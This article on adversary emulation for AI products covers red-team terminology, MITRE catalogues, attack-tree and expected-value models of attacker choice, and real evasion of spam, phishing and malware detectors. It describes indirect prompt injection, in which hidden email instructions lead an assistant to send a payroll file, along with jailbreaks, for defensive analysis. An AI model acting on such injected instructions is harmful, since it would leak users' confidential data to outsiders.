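# Adversary emulation for AI systems: how attackers choose between AI and conventional weaknesses

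## Adversary emulation and the parts of an AI product

Adversary emulation is a security exercise in which a team attacks a system with the goals, resources and methods of a particular real attacker. The team, called a red team, works with the owner's permission so that defenders can learn from the attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry for *red team*, describes the group's purpose as showing what successful attacks would do and which defences work.

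Much of the vocabulary comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines adversary emulation as assessing security by applying threat intelligence about specific adversaries and how they operate. Threat intelligence is evidence about real attackers' targets, tools and behaviour once inside a system. MITRE ran early exercises of this kind in a research environment it opened in 2010 on a live part of its corporate network. Some staff imitated documented attackers while others hunted for them in the monitoring data. MITRE measured success mainly by how well the hunters detected the documented behaviour.

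An emulation plan turns the evidence into steps a red team can follow. For *Adversary Emulation Plans*, MITRE staff used public reports on the hacking group APT3 to work out how an operator could behave in the same general way, with some freedom over the exact commands. The reports covered malware and the first break-in well, but few described how attackers move from one step to the next, so the staff filled in the sequence from general red-team experience. Even a well-documented emulation is partly informed guesswork, and for AI products the guesswork is greater. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes real attacks on AI as rare so far, which leaves Google's AI red team with less history to copy. The team also reads current research to judge which attacks are practical and which are still too theoretical.

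In an imagined case, a company gives its workers an assistant built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer what people write to it. The assistant can read a worker's email and the documents colleagues have shared with them, and can send messages on the worker's behalf. An outsider wants the payroll file, a spreadsheet of names, salaries and bank details on the company's shared drive. The outsider has no account at the company but, like anyone else, can email its workers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who work on red teaming at Microsoft, describes a similar imagined case in which a scammer emails hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises mail, and the assistant then outputs a malicious link.

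### Five ways to test the assistant

The company could order several kinds of test, and vendors sometimes use their names interchangeably. The tests are easier to tell apart by their inputs and outputs than by their names.

| Exercise | What it starts from | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A list of known flaws, and the machines or code to check | Which of those flaws appear, usually with a severity rating |
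| Penetration test | An agreed target and a time limit | Weaknesses that the testers managed to exploit, and how far they got |
| Safety benchmark | A fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule | A score for the model, comparable with other models' scores |
| Model-only red teaming | A model, and behaviours it should not show | Inputs that produced those behaviours, often with a success rate |
| Adversary emulation | A specified attacker, and the whole working system | The route the team took towards the attacker's goal, and which steps the defenders stopped, noticed or missed |

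A scan of the assistant might find an outdated library on its server. A penetration tester might exploit that library to show that the server can be broken into, and stop there. A benchmark would score the model on refusing dangerous requests, and a model-only red team might find a phrasing that gets past the refusals. The company could read all four reports and still not know whether the outsider would get the payroll file.

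The line between penetration testing and emulation is the least sharp of these. In both, people break into real systems under agreed rules of engagement, which cover targets, forbidden acts, data handling, logging and stopping. Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, say emulation differs because threat intelligence determines what the team does. They warn red teams against using a technique merely because their tool can perform it, since that tests the defences against the team's own habits and teaches the company little about the attackers it worries about. Even within MITRE, people use "red teaming" differently. Pennington and colleagues count emulation as one type of red-team engagement, while Strom and colleagues reserve the term for exercises that don't use known threat intelligence.

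Bullwinkel and colleagues value benchmarks for comparing many models on one dataset, but a dataset can only measure kinds of harm that someone has already defined. A benchmark also captures little about where a model will be used. The same model could help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, and its score would be identical even though a failure would be far more serious with patient records.

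*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) measures how common model-only red teaming is in published research. It draws on an earlier systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones, and charts which stages of an attack each group reported. Every AI paper described exploiting an AI component, but none described scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The conventional papers covered more of the stages, but none described an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only published papers, and practice inside companies may differ. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, tests for both AI and conventional weaknesses.

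### What the product consists of

An AI product is a deployed service made up of one or more models and everything around them, including software, data, accounts, hosting and people. Any part that is not a trained model is a conventional component. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents the simplest version as a sequence. An input arrives, software prepares it, the model processes it, and further software decides what to do with the result. Some inputs never reach the model. In systems that watch a network for intruders, for example, traffic that matches a known pattern often takes a separate route that uses no machine learning.

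The model gets the most attention, but on its own it is worth little to many attackers. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that a model in isolation is generally not an attractive target, except for theft of its weights, the numbers produced by training. The weights are valuable to a competitor or a foreign state, but the payroll thief has no use for them. The thief could instead use influence over the model's output, because other software acts on that output.

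Before each conversation, the developer's software passes the model a system prompt, which contains instructions on how to behave and which functions it may use. An attacker who reads this prompt learns how the product works and perhaps what it can reach. If they can also edit it, they control the instructions for every user at once.

The assistant also needs a way to find documents. Many products use a retrieval store, an index of text from which software picks passages relevant to a request and passes them to the model. An attacker who can read the store may get the documents directly. If the company built the index with an account that could open everything, it may already contain the payroll figures, without the protections of the original file. An attacker with write access can plant text in the store and wait for the model to read it.

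Tools are functions that the software runs at the model's request, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a message. They allow a manipulated model to move data, when it could otherwise only produce misleading text. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that most AI-related security issues appear only once a product gives the model access to sensitive information and the ability to take actions, such as unlocking a front door.

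What the assistant's tools can reach depends on accounts and permissions. If the assistant has only the current user's permissions, an attacker who hijacks it can open only what that user could. That probably includes the payroll file in a payroll clerk's session, but not in a junior engineer's. Some companies, as a shortcut, give the assistant one powerful account for all users, which lets an attacker reach the file by hijacking any session. An attacker who has stolen the clerk's password can open the file without the assistant.

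The hosting beneath all of this consists of servers, networks, cloud storage, backups and logs. An attacker who breaks in here can expose stored conversations and the secret keys the assistant uses to log in to other services, or shut the product down. The software on those servers relies on libraries, which are code that other people wrote and that the product's developers may forget to update. In one AI product, Bullwinkel and colleagues found a well-known kind of flaw unrelated to the model, an outdated library for handling video files that could have let an attacker reach internal resources.

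The training pipeline is the data, code and machines that produce the model or adjust it later. Sinha and colleagues note that an attacker could steal training datasets, training methods, model designs or weights, or disrupt the training process. An attacker could also tamper with the pipeline. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who corrupted a machine-learning system by changing its source code without altering the training data. Attacking the pipeline is an indirect route for the payroll thief, particularly if the company rents its model from a supplier and trains nothing itself.

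That leaves the staff and users. Administrators can change permissions, developers can change code, and the payroll clerk can attach the file to an email. A convincing message that appears to come from the finance director might be enough to persuade one of them to help an attacker, and the same message would work just as well at a company with no AI.

### Terms for attacks on a model

Evasion means getting something malicious past a detector, such as a phishing page that a classifier accepts as harmless. Machine learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for inputs that make a trained model misclassify. Apruzzese and colleagues prefer to use it for the attacker's goal, because there are many ways to get past a detector, some of which do not involve the model. Poisoning is tampering with what a model learns from, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Model extraction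 is stealing a model or making a working copy, for instance by sending it many questions and training a substitute on the answers.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection targets the instructions that the product's developer gave the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the product to try to override those instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, so that the model acts for the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the indirect kind a cross-prompt injection attack. They attribute it to the training of language models, which learn to follow instructions and have trouble telling one source of text from another.

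Jailbreaks and injections are easy to confuse, but the payroll case shows the difference. Emailing a spreadsheet is an ordinary office task that no developer trains a model to refuse, so the outsider may not need a jailbreak. The outsider does need an injection to make the assistant follow instructions in a stranger's email. It has to be indirect because the outsider cannot type into the assistant.

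Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's inner workings, which permits gradient-based attacks. These use the model's internal derivatives (how much the output shifts for each small change to the input) to compute an input that makes the model err. Black-box access hides the inner workings, so the attacker typically learns about the model only by sending inputs and watching outputs.

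Papers use the colour terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that called an attacker without access to the training data white-box, while another called almost the same attacker gray-box. They recommend dropping the terms and stating, for every component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero. That knowledge can differ between the assistant's components. If anybody can download its model, the outsider can study the model at leisure and still know nothing about the filter that checks incoming mail first.

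### The two catalogues

Red teams describe their actions using two MITRE catalogues of attacker behaviour. One of them, ATT&CK, covers conventional systems. It grew out of MITRE's own emulation exercises, and its first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. A tactic is an attacker's short-term goal, a technique is a way of reaching it, and a procedure is the exact way somebody carried out the technique. Together they are called TTPs. For example, an intruder who wants to learn about the surrounding network (the tactic) may look up its configuration (the technique) by running the Windows command ipconfig (the procedure). Support staff run the same command every day, which is one reason Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist in which every entry needs an alarm.

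ATLAS does the same job for AI systems and takes its design from ATT&CK. ATT&CK is based on observed attacks, whereas ATLAS, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research group with industry members, also includes realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. An entry in ATLAS therefore does not prove that any criminal has used the technique. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that helps users tell emerging threats from mature ones. The same project also added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and expanded coverage of AI agents.

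The same project produced some of the first emulation scenarios for AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. In May 2026 the code was still awaiting public release, so ready-made emulation for AI products is at an early stage. The division between the catalogues is also changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list a version of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, that adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the catalogue for company networks. A team emulating the payroll thief would need both catalogues in any case, because the attack might begin with an injected instruction and end with an ordinary file transfer.

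### Where the thesis comes from

An attack path is a sequence of steps from an attacker's starting position to a goal. The path of least resistance is the one the attacker expects to give the best return for the money, effort and risk involved. The central claim about AI products is that attackers look for this path across the whole system and do not much care whether it runs through a model.

Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities, security companies and Meta, argued in 2022 that attackers face whole systems, rarely a model on its own, and that economics drives both attackers and defenders. Research on attacks against machine learning had grown to thousands of papers, many of them about sophisticated attacks on a single model, but the attackers whom practitioners met mostly used simple tactics. A threat model states who may attack, what they want, what they know and can do, and how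 they would proceed. The group wanted every threat model to cover each component of the system and to include costs.

Three years later, Sinha and colleagues wrote that adversaries "do not delineate between an 'AI problem' or a 'software problem'". They credit the idea to the 2022 paper and use it to argue for merging AI and conventional red teams. Their opponents hold that AI and ordinary software are different in kind, and that rules made for one will hold back work on the other. Sinha and colleagues reply that, even if the systems differ, an attacker can choose freely between them. They seem right about the attacker's choice, but their reply leaves open how much specialist skill a team needs to imitate that choice well.

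Fabian and Rosenblatt give a more even-handed version based on Google's experience. In some cases attacking the AI is the path of least resistance, and in others a traditional exploit is. They give no figures for how often each occurs. The sources are not three independent confirmations, since Sinha and colleagues rely on the 2022 paper for this point. Google's version is still the most useful for an exercise because it doesn't assume where the weak point is. An attacker could reach the payroll file by planting a sentence in an email the assistant reads or by stealing a clerk's password. Which is easier depends on how the company checks logins, what its mail filter catches, and whether the assistant can send an attachment without approval.

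## How an attacker chooses among attack paths

The outsider who wants the payroll file could try to get it in several ways, but has limited money and time. To predict which one they will choose, the company has to list the options and estimate how much money and time each would take. Security analysts often do this with an attack tree, a method Schneier (1999) explained in *Attack Trees*, an article in a programming magazine.

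### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. Analysts keep splitting the branches until they reach steps simple enough to estimate. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of those below an AND node. In Schneier's example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly in the first place. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the burglar has to listen in and get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

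The analyst estimates a cost for each of the lowest steps and passes the costs up the tree. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. The cost at the top is that of the cheapest complete attack. In the payroll tree, the top is an OR node with branches for stealing a clerk's password, tricking the assistant and finding a stray copy of the file. Tricking the assistant is an AND node because the email has to get past the mail filter, the model has to follow the hidden instructions, and the assistant needs permission to open and send the file.

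Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. PGP's users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but the tree contained many easier attacks, such as recording the victim's keystrokes or altering the program on the victim's computer. He concluded that key length was probably one of the least important factors in PGP's security. Gradient-based attacks on AI systems may be similar, since they attract a lot of research but an attacker can often do without them.

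Steps that serve more than one purpose are hard to represent in a tree. The outsider could use a clerk's password to open the file directly, or to send the assistant an email from inside the company, which the mail filter might treat more leniently. Jürgenson and Willemson point out in *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations* that a tree cannot represent a step shared between otherwise separate attacks, and they switch to a more general graph. In a common form of attack graph, each node is a state, meaning what the attacker controls or knows at that moment, and each arrow is a step to another state. Each step has a cost, a chance of success and a risk of getting caught. The outsider needs a route along the arrows from "has no account" to "has the file".

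A computer can search such a graph for the route that takes the least effort. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) did this against software that detects phishing websites, in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. Each state was a phishing site described by 30 features, such as its links, security certificate and domain age, and each step made one feature look more legitimate. Changes that take up to a day counted as one unit of effort, and changes that take weeks, such as building up visitor traffic, counted as four. The search always extended the lowest-effort route found so far, until it reached a version of the site that the detector accepted.

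The four detectors tested ranged from 92.7% to 96.5% in accuracy, but the median cost of the cheapest way to evade them was two units for each. Most of the edits changed the same three low-cost features. The researchers then built detectors that relied mainly on features that were expensive to change, but they kept the security certificate, which a phisher can replace within a day at no charge, and the median stayed at two. The researchers chose the costs themselves and simulated the attacker, so this is weak evidence about real phishers. It does show that a better model can help very little if attackers can still evade it with a low-cost change.

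### The value of a path

The cheapest path is not always the best one, because it may rarely work. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Processing Multi-Parameter Attacktrees with Estimated Parameter Values*, use a formula from earlier work by Buldas and colleagues that brings in the chance of success and the risk of capture. In slightly condensed form, it is:

**expected net value = p × V − c − L**

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the goal is worth to the attacker, *c* is the cost of trying, and *L* is the expected loss from capture. To find *L*, the analyst multiplies the chance of capture by the penalty, separately for successful and failed attempts, then adds the two results, weighted by the chances of success and failure. The penalty can include fines, legal costs and lost customers, as in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), where the attacker is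 a business trying to take a competitor's market share.

The attacker spends *c* whether or not the attempt works. If a path has several steps that must all succeed, its total *c* is the sum of the values for each step, and its chance of success is the product of their chances, provided the steps are independent. For example, a path with three independent steps that each work half the time works one time in eight.

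The table below applies the formula to the payroll file, which is worth $20,000 to the outsider. **All the numbers are invented**, and they don't yet include the risk of capture.

| Path | Cost | Chance of success | Cost ÷ chance | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | $500 | 30% | $1,667 | $5,500 |
| Indirect prompt injection | $200 | 10% | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Search for exposed storage | $50 | 2% | $2,500 | $350 |
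| Gradient-based attack | $15,000 | 25% | $60,000 | −$10,000 |

The gradient-based attack is more likely to work than the prompt injection, but it loses the attacker $10,000 on average. The "cost ÷ chance" column gives the payroll file's break-even value for each path. An attacker would have to value the file at more than $60,000 for the gradient-based attack to be profitable on average.

### Trying one path after another

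An outside attacker who fails on one path can try another, and the order of attempts affects how much they spend. If the result of one attempt does not change the odds of the others, the attacker spends least on average by trying paths in ascending order of cost divided by chance of success. Ünlüyurt (2025) gives this rule in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of research on ordering tests with known costs and odds. Researchers have rediscovered the rule many times, according to *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020).

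The proof needs only two neighbouring paths, A and B. Trying A first costs c<sub>A</sub>, plus c<sub>B</sub> if A fails, for an average of c<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p<sub>A</sub>) × c<sub>B</sub>. Trying B first costs an average of c<sub>B</sub> + (1 − p<sub>B</sub>) × c<sub>A</sub>. The first average minus the second is p<sub>B</sub> × c<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>A</sub> × c<sub>B</sub>, so trying A first costs less on average exactly when c<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>A</sub> is smaller than c<sub>B</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>. The attacker can therefore keep lowering a sequence's average cost by swapping neighbours that are out of order until none remain.

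By this rule, the outsider starts with the stolen login, then tries prompt injection, then searches for exposed storage. All three fail with probability 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 62%, so the outsider gets the file about 38% of the time. They always pay the $500, pay the $200 in the 70% of cases where the login fails, and pay the $50 in the 63% of cases where the injection fails too. The average cost is about $672, and the expected net value is about $6,980. Launching all three at once would cost $750. Jürgenson and Willemson prove more generally that, in their serial model, an attacker who can skip or abandon steps does at least as well as one who commits to everything in advance, and strictly better if every step costs something.

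The freedom to stop also matters within a path. When several steps must all succeed, Ünlüyurt's review gives the cheapest order as ascending cost divided by the chance of *failure*, so that a cheap step likely to fail comes early. Say the $200 injection consists of a $40 check on whether the assistant acts on outside email, with a 25% chance of a yes, and $160 of work on the wording, with a 40% chance of success. The path still works 10% of the time. But an outsider who makes the check first spends only $80 on average, because three times out of four they stop there. The injection's ratio falls from $2,000 to $800, which puts it ahead of the stolen login. An analyst who prices whole paths and overlooks the cheap early checks can therefore get the attacker's first move wrong. (The rest of the example keeps the full $200.)

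Independence is a bigger assumption. A failed login might alert the company's security staff, who would then watch for other attacks. If the alert halved the injection's chance of success to 5%, starting with the login would lower the overall chance from 38% to 35%. Starting with the quieter injection would avoid this and leave the outsider about $680 better off on average, whereas the ordering rule saves only about $15 over taking the three paths in the opposite order. Attackers therefore have good reason to leave noisy steps until late, even when the ratio would put them first. Ünlüyurt notes that finding the best order is NP-complete once outcomes can depend on each other in any way, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

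Average cost also suits some attackers better than others. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) recommends it for an attacker who targets many similar systems, and treats an attack's maximum cost as a separate measure. An attacker with little money may care more about the maximum. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) defines the attacker's problem as maximizing expected damage within a fixed budget. With $250, the outsider could not afford the stolen login and could try only the injection and the storage search, which together succeed about 12% of the time.

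### When one price changes

Suppose the company now strengthens its login, perhaps by requiring a physical security key, so that the stolen password works only 3% of the time. The login's ratio rises to about $16,667. Prompt injection becomes the first choice, the storage search comes second, and the overall chance of success falls to about 14%. The login is still worth trying, but only barely, with an expected net value of $100. Adding a 1% chance of losing $15,000 from being caught would make it not worth trying.

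The assistant hasn't changed, and the outsider has the same goal and abilities as before. The outsider switched to the assistant because the relative difficulty of the attack paths changed. A company that looked only at where attacks begin might wrongly conclude that a new kind of attacker, one interested in AI, had appeared. If the company later stopped the assistant from acting on outside email, the outsider might go back to passwords or to the storage search.

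The example also shows a limit on what the company can gain from any single repair. An outsider who will make only one attempt starts by choosing the login, which is worth $5,500 to them. Once the login's chance of success drops below 11.5%, the injection is worth more, at $1,800, and they switch to it. Hardening the login further does nothing against this attacker, so improving the login can reduce their expected gain by at most $3,700. An outsider who tries every path does lose a little more as the login improves, but they would still have a 12% chance of success even if the login were perfect.

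Schneier's safe shows the same pattern. The cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Schneier supposes that if the owner pays that person more, the bribe rises to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the same person.

### Counting the attacker's time

Apruzzese and colleagues want costs in threat models because defenders cannot prepare for everything, and real attackers act only when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. The attacker's costs therefore affect how likely an attack is. A defence against a devastating attack can be a poor investment if nobody would find that attack worth the trouble. (Whether a given defence pays for itself also depends on its own price and on the damage it prevents.)

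Research on attacks against machine learning has mostly measured the wrong costs, or none. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that 27% did not mention costs. In a later talk, they reported that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and that none counted human effort. Attack papers usually counted queries, the inputs an attacker sends to a model. Query counts can be misleading. In one phishing-evasion contest, the team with the fewest queries took the longest to finish. The group suggests estimating human effort from the time it takes to write an attack's code, which they admit is imperfect. The price of that effort can also fall, for example if AI agents take over some of the work.

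Building an attack tool can take more work than computing an attack. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued this in a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said that computing an input to fool a malware detector takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the criminals to rebuild their tools. Battista Biggio, a researcher, replied that his group had never tried to defeat a complete antivirus product and had wanted to show that some detector designs are much weaker than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, since Berlin was describing attackers who work at scale and researchers usually imagine subtle ones.

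An expensive attack can be worth developing if it works on many targets, because the attacker pays for the engineering only once. Suppose the $15,000 gradient-based attack is all development cost, and the finished tool has the same 25% chance against any company that uses the same model. Each attempt then earns $5,000 on average, so the attack makes money from the fourth target onwards. Spread over 100 companies, it costs $150 per target and its ratio is $600, lower than anything else in the table. Berlin's bet is the main reason to doubt this calculation, because the attacker won't recover the investment if defenders block the tool after a few uses. A company that uses a popular model should still be slower to dismiss expensive attacks than one with an unusual system.

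Analysts can rarely give exact figures for these calculations, so Jürgenson and Willemson, in their work on estimated values, let them give a range and a level of confidence instead. In one example about a company leaking information, the top of the range for the attacker's gain was almost five times the bottom. The attacker's expected profit was still positive across its whole 90% range, so the decision to act did not depend on a precise figure. The method assumes that the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, and neither assumption holds if one expert is overconfident about everything.

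### Attackers who do not fit the model

The usual assumption, which Willemson (2010) calls the rational attacker paradigm, is that the attacker chooses whatever gives the best expected outcome. Real attackers depart from this in several ways, some of which undermine the model more than others.

Attackers act on what they believe, and they may know little. If the outsider has not heard about the new login, they will probably still begin with a stolen password. Even experienced people with a clear goal often choose a poor order. For *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) asked motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check parts to find a fault as fast as possible, then applied the cost-over-chance rule to each mechanic's own estimates. The new order cut the expected time by an average of 14%, and in one case from 50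 minutes to 32. It was still faster when the estimates were off by a factor of up to about 2.5. One mechanic accepted the new order, but another rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of cause and effect through the engine.

The mechanics agreed on which checks took longer but disagreed sharply about which faults were likely, perhaps because some serviced new motorcycles and others old ones. Attackers may be similar. They can find out the price of a stolen password more easily than how often it works at a particular company, and they judge the odds by what they have attacked before.

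Attackers also differ in skill. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, notes that the costs in its attack tree assume an attacker who hires other people. For a skilled intruder, time estimates might be more useful. Somebody who has spent years stealing passwords can steal another with little effort, but would need much more effort to learn prompt injection. The model can include this difference only if the company draws up separate cost estimates for each kind of attacker.

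Other attackers value success at far more than $20,000, or in ways that are hard to express in money. A person who hopes to impress other hackers might choose the gradient-based attack because it is difficult. A foreign intelligence service that must have this company's payroll data could try all four paths and succeed about 54% of the time. Apruzzese and colleagues add that even states have limited resources, and that researchers who assume unlimited ones should say so. Willemson describes an alternative model in which the attacker first maximises the chance of success and then looks for the best outcome. This model fits the intelligence service better than the thief.

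An estimate of what an attacker will gain cannot replace an estimate of what the defender will lose. Some analysts defend assuming a rational attacker as a worst case, since any other choice would leave the attacker worse off, but a choice that is worse for the attacker can be just as bad for the victim, or worse. An outsider who spends $15,000 on the gradient-based attack after everything else has failed loses money on average, yet raises the company's chance of losing the file from 38% to 54%. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that attack and defence are not a zero-sum game. If ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains, but the company that sold the detector may lose almost nothing and might even earn money by helping with the recovery.

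### Making the claim testable

An analyst could make the formula fit any of these attackers after the attack. If the outsider ignores an easy injection and steals a password, perhaps injection was hard for them. If they choose the gradient-based attack, perhaps they valued the prestige. "Attackers take the path of least resistance" is then true whatever happens, so a company can't use it to predict anything. Kalagnanam and Henrion had the same problem with their mechanics. The order the mechanics followed was a poor way to save time, but the researchers could not rule out that the mechanics wanted something else, such as the longest job a customer would accept.

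To make the claim testable, analysts would have to write down how much money and time each attack path takes, and its chance of success, before they see what the attacker does. They would have to base these estimates on something other than attackers' past choices, such as the asking price of stolen passwords, the hours a red team needs to get an injection working, or the share of test emails that pass the mail filter. They would also need to state who the attacker is and what the attacker knows.

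The prediction can allow for uncertainty. *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014) treats the attacker's odds and preferences as unknown and forecasts the attacker's choice by calculating how often each option would be best. If the company knew only that a stolen password works between 10% and 40% of the time, with every value equally likely, and kept the other invented numbers, the login would be the attacker's best option in half of the cases and prompt injection in the other half. A single attack would be weak evidence against such a forecast, but a long series of attacks could show it to be wrong.

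A better test would be for the company to strengthen its login, change nothing else, and count attempts of each kind before and after, including the ones that fail. If attackers respond to how difficult each attack is, and know about the new login, password attempts should fall and injections should rise. If they mostly follow habit, they will keep trying passwords and fail more often. Incident reports alone would not settle the question, because they leave out attempts that nobody noticed.

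Even a clear shift from password theft to prompt injection could mean either that individual attackers changed their methods or that the password thieves gave up while people who already knew prompt injection carried on. A company deciding which weakness to fix can treat these alike, because the next attack will probably be an injection either way. But a red team imitating a particular group has to know which happened, because a group that only steals passwords will keep doing so after the price changes.

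## What attackers of machine-learning detectors have been seen to do

Criminals were trying to get past machine-learning detectors for spam, phishing and malware long before companies gave their staff AI assistants, so detectors offer a longer record of how attackers behave. The most detailed account is still the 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, with case studies from a social network, a security company and two contests. These cases are old, dating from 2020 to 2022. The later studies discussed here mostly reassess older incidents or test attacks that researchers built themselves, so they add few direct observations of criminals.

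### Facebook's four layers

In much of the research, a spammer faces a single classifier that labels a post "block" or "allow", and can keep adjusting the post until the label changes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's system as having four layers, the first three of which depend little on what the post says.

The first layer checks whether actions come from a person or a program. This stops the rapid series of test posts that many published attacks need. The second checks for fake and hijacked accounts. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast. Only the fourth examines the content, for example for nudity or hate speech. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are most useful in this fourth layer.

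In an attack tree this defence would be an AND node, because the spammer has to pass all four layers. Trial and error is slow and confusing, because a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The responses vary because the layers share information about suspicious accounts, so an account that looks slightly fake may get a lower posting limit.

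Professional spammers also have to post a lot, because a single spam post earns very little, and the volume gives them away. Somebody who posted rarely and imitated an ordinary user would be harder to catch, but Facebook can tolerate missing a few such people because their method takes a lot of work for a small return. The case study explains why a computed attack on the content classifier would often be wasted effort, but it gives no figures for what spammers tried or how many each layer stopped.

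### How phishers changed their pages

The second case study concerns an unnamed security company that uses image classifiers to spot web pages imitating well-known brands. In July 2022 its detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them with confidence. Two of the researchers searched screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. They stopped once they had found 100 candidates, after viewing about 4,600 pages. The other pages they viewed were hard to classify for more ordinary reasons, such as a new logo missing from the detector's training data.

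The phishers' methods were simple. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company name and 13 had no logo. Some pages combined several tricks, and a few contained misspellings such as "Passwrd", which a person can still read but a keyword search would miss. Phishers have used similar methods against text-reading software for decades.

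The phishers attacked the model by changing the picture that the classifiers saw, although they used methods that need no knowledge of machine learning, so none of this shows attackers avoiding the model.

A phishing page also has to fool the person who opens it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this on 470 people in the United States, using 28 of the same 100 pages. Participants recognised the evasive pages as phishing 63% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary phishing pages. If those rates held outside the study, an evasive page would have to get past detectors about a third more often than an ordinary one just to catch the same number of victims. (Yuan and colleagues describe the 28 pages as having bypassed the detector, although the original study says only that the detector was uncertain about them.)

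People are more likely to recognize a phishing page after some changes than after others. The researchers altered some pages themselves to fool their own detector. Participants caught 85% of those with added typing errors, but only 50% to 56% of those with a new background, extra images at the bottom or a visible password, about the same as for ordinary phishing. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so real users would probably do worse. The ordinary pages also came from a dataset released in 2018, and part of the gap between 63% and 51% may reflect how well the phishers built their pages in general.

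### Two contests

In the 2021 phishing-evasion contest, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, until all seven detectors gave each page a phishing probability below 10%. They couldn't see inside the detectors, but they got the exact probability back after every query. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages, and the organisers ranked them by fewest queries used.

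| Final place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The winners were a team of two and took 42 days, which is seven times as many person-days, although Apruzzese and colleagues say eight. The difference in effort was probably less than sevenfold, because nobody recorded the hours worked and the winners say they spent some of the time waiting to see how others were doing.

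The scoring also affected the choice of method. The winners say they first planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries, but dropped the idea because it would have lost them the contest. They relied instead on their knowledge of web-page code. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack, which took about 30 times as many queries as the winners' but perhaps little human work. A criminal might well prefer the fourth team's method against a detector that answers unlimited queries, but it would be a poor choice against Facebook's first layer, which checks for automation.

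A malware contest a year earlier had a similar result. The winning defence combined known malware signatures, machine learning and a check for people probing the detector, and it stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program. Unlike criminals, contestants don't risk arrest, but the result shows that a simple method can be enough even when the defenders expect an attack on the model.

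### What researchers studied, and what happened outside the laboratory

The 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues checked for costs came from four conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% evaluated only neural networks, 80% ran experiments on benchmarks and 63% used images. Only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% experimented on a deployed system.

A few papers considered attackers who ignore the model. In one, the attack targeted the software that shrinks images before they reach the model. The shrunken image showed something different from the original, so the model labelled it correctly but the system as a whole was still wrong. The review's figures show that research published up to 2021 contained little about the detectors criminals were trying to evade, but they don't show that the published attacks would fail.

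There were also few public records of attacks. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but a search for "evasion" found two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six.

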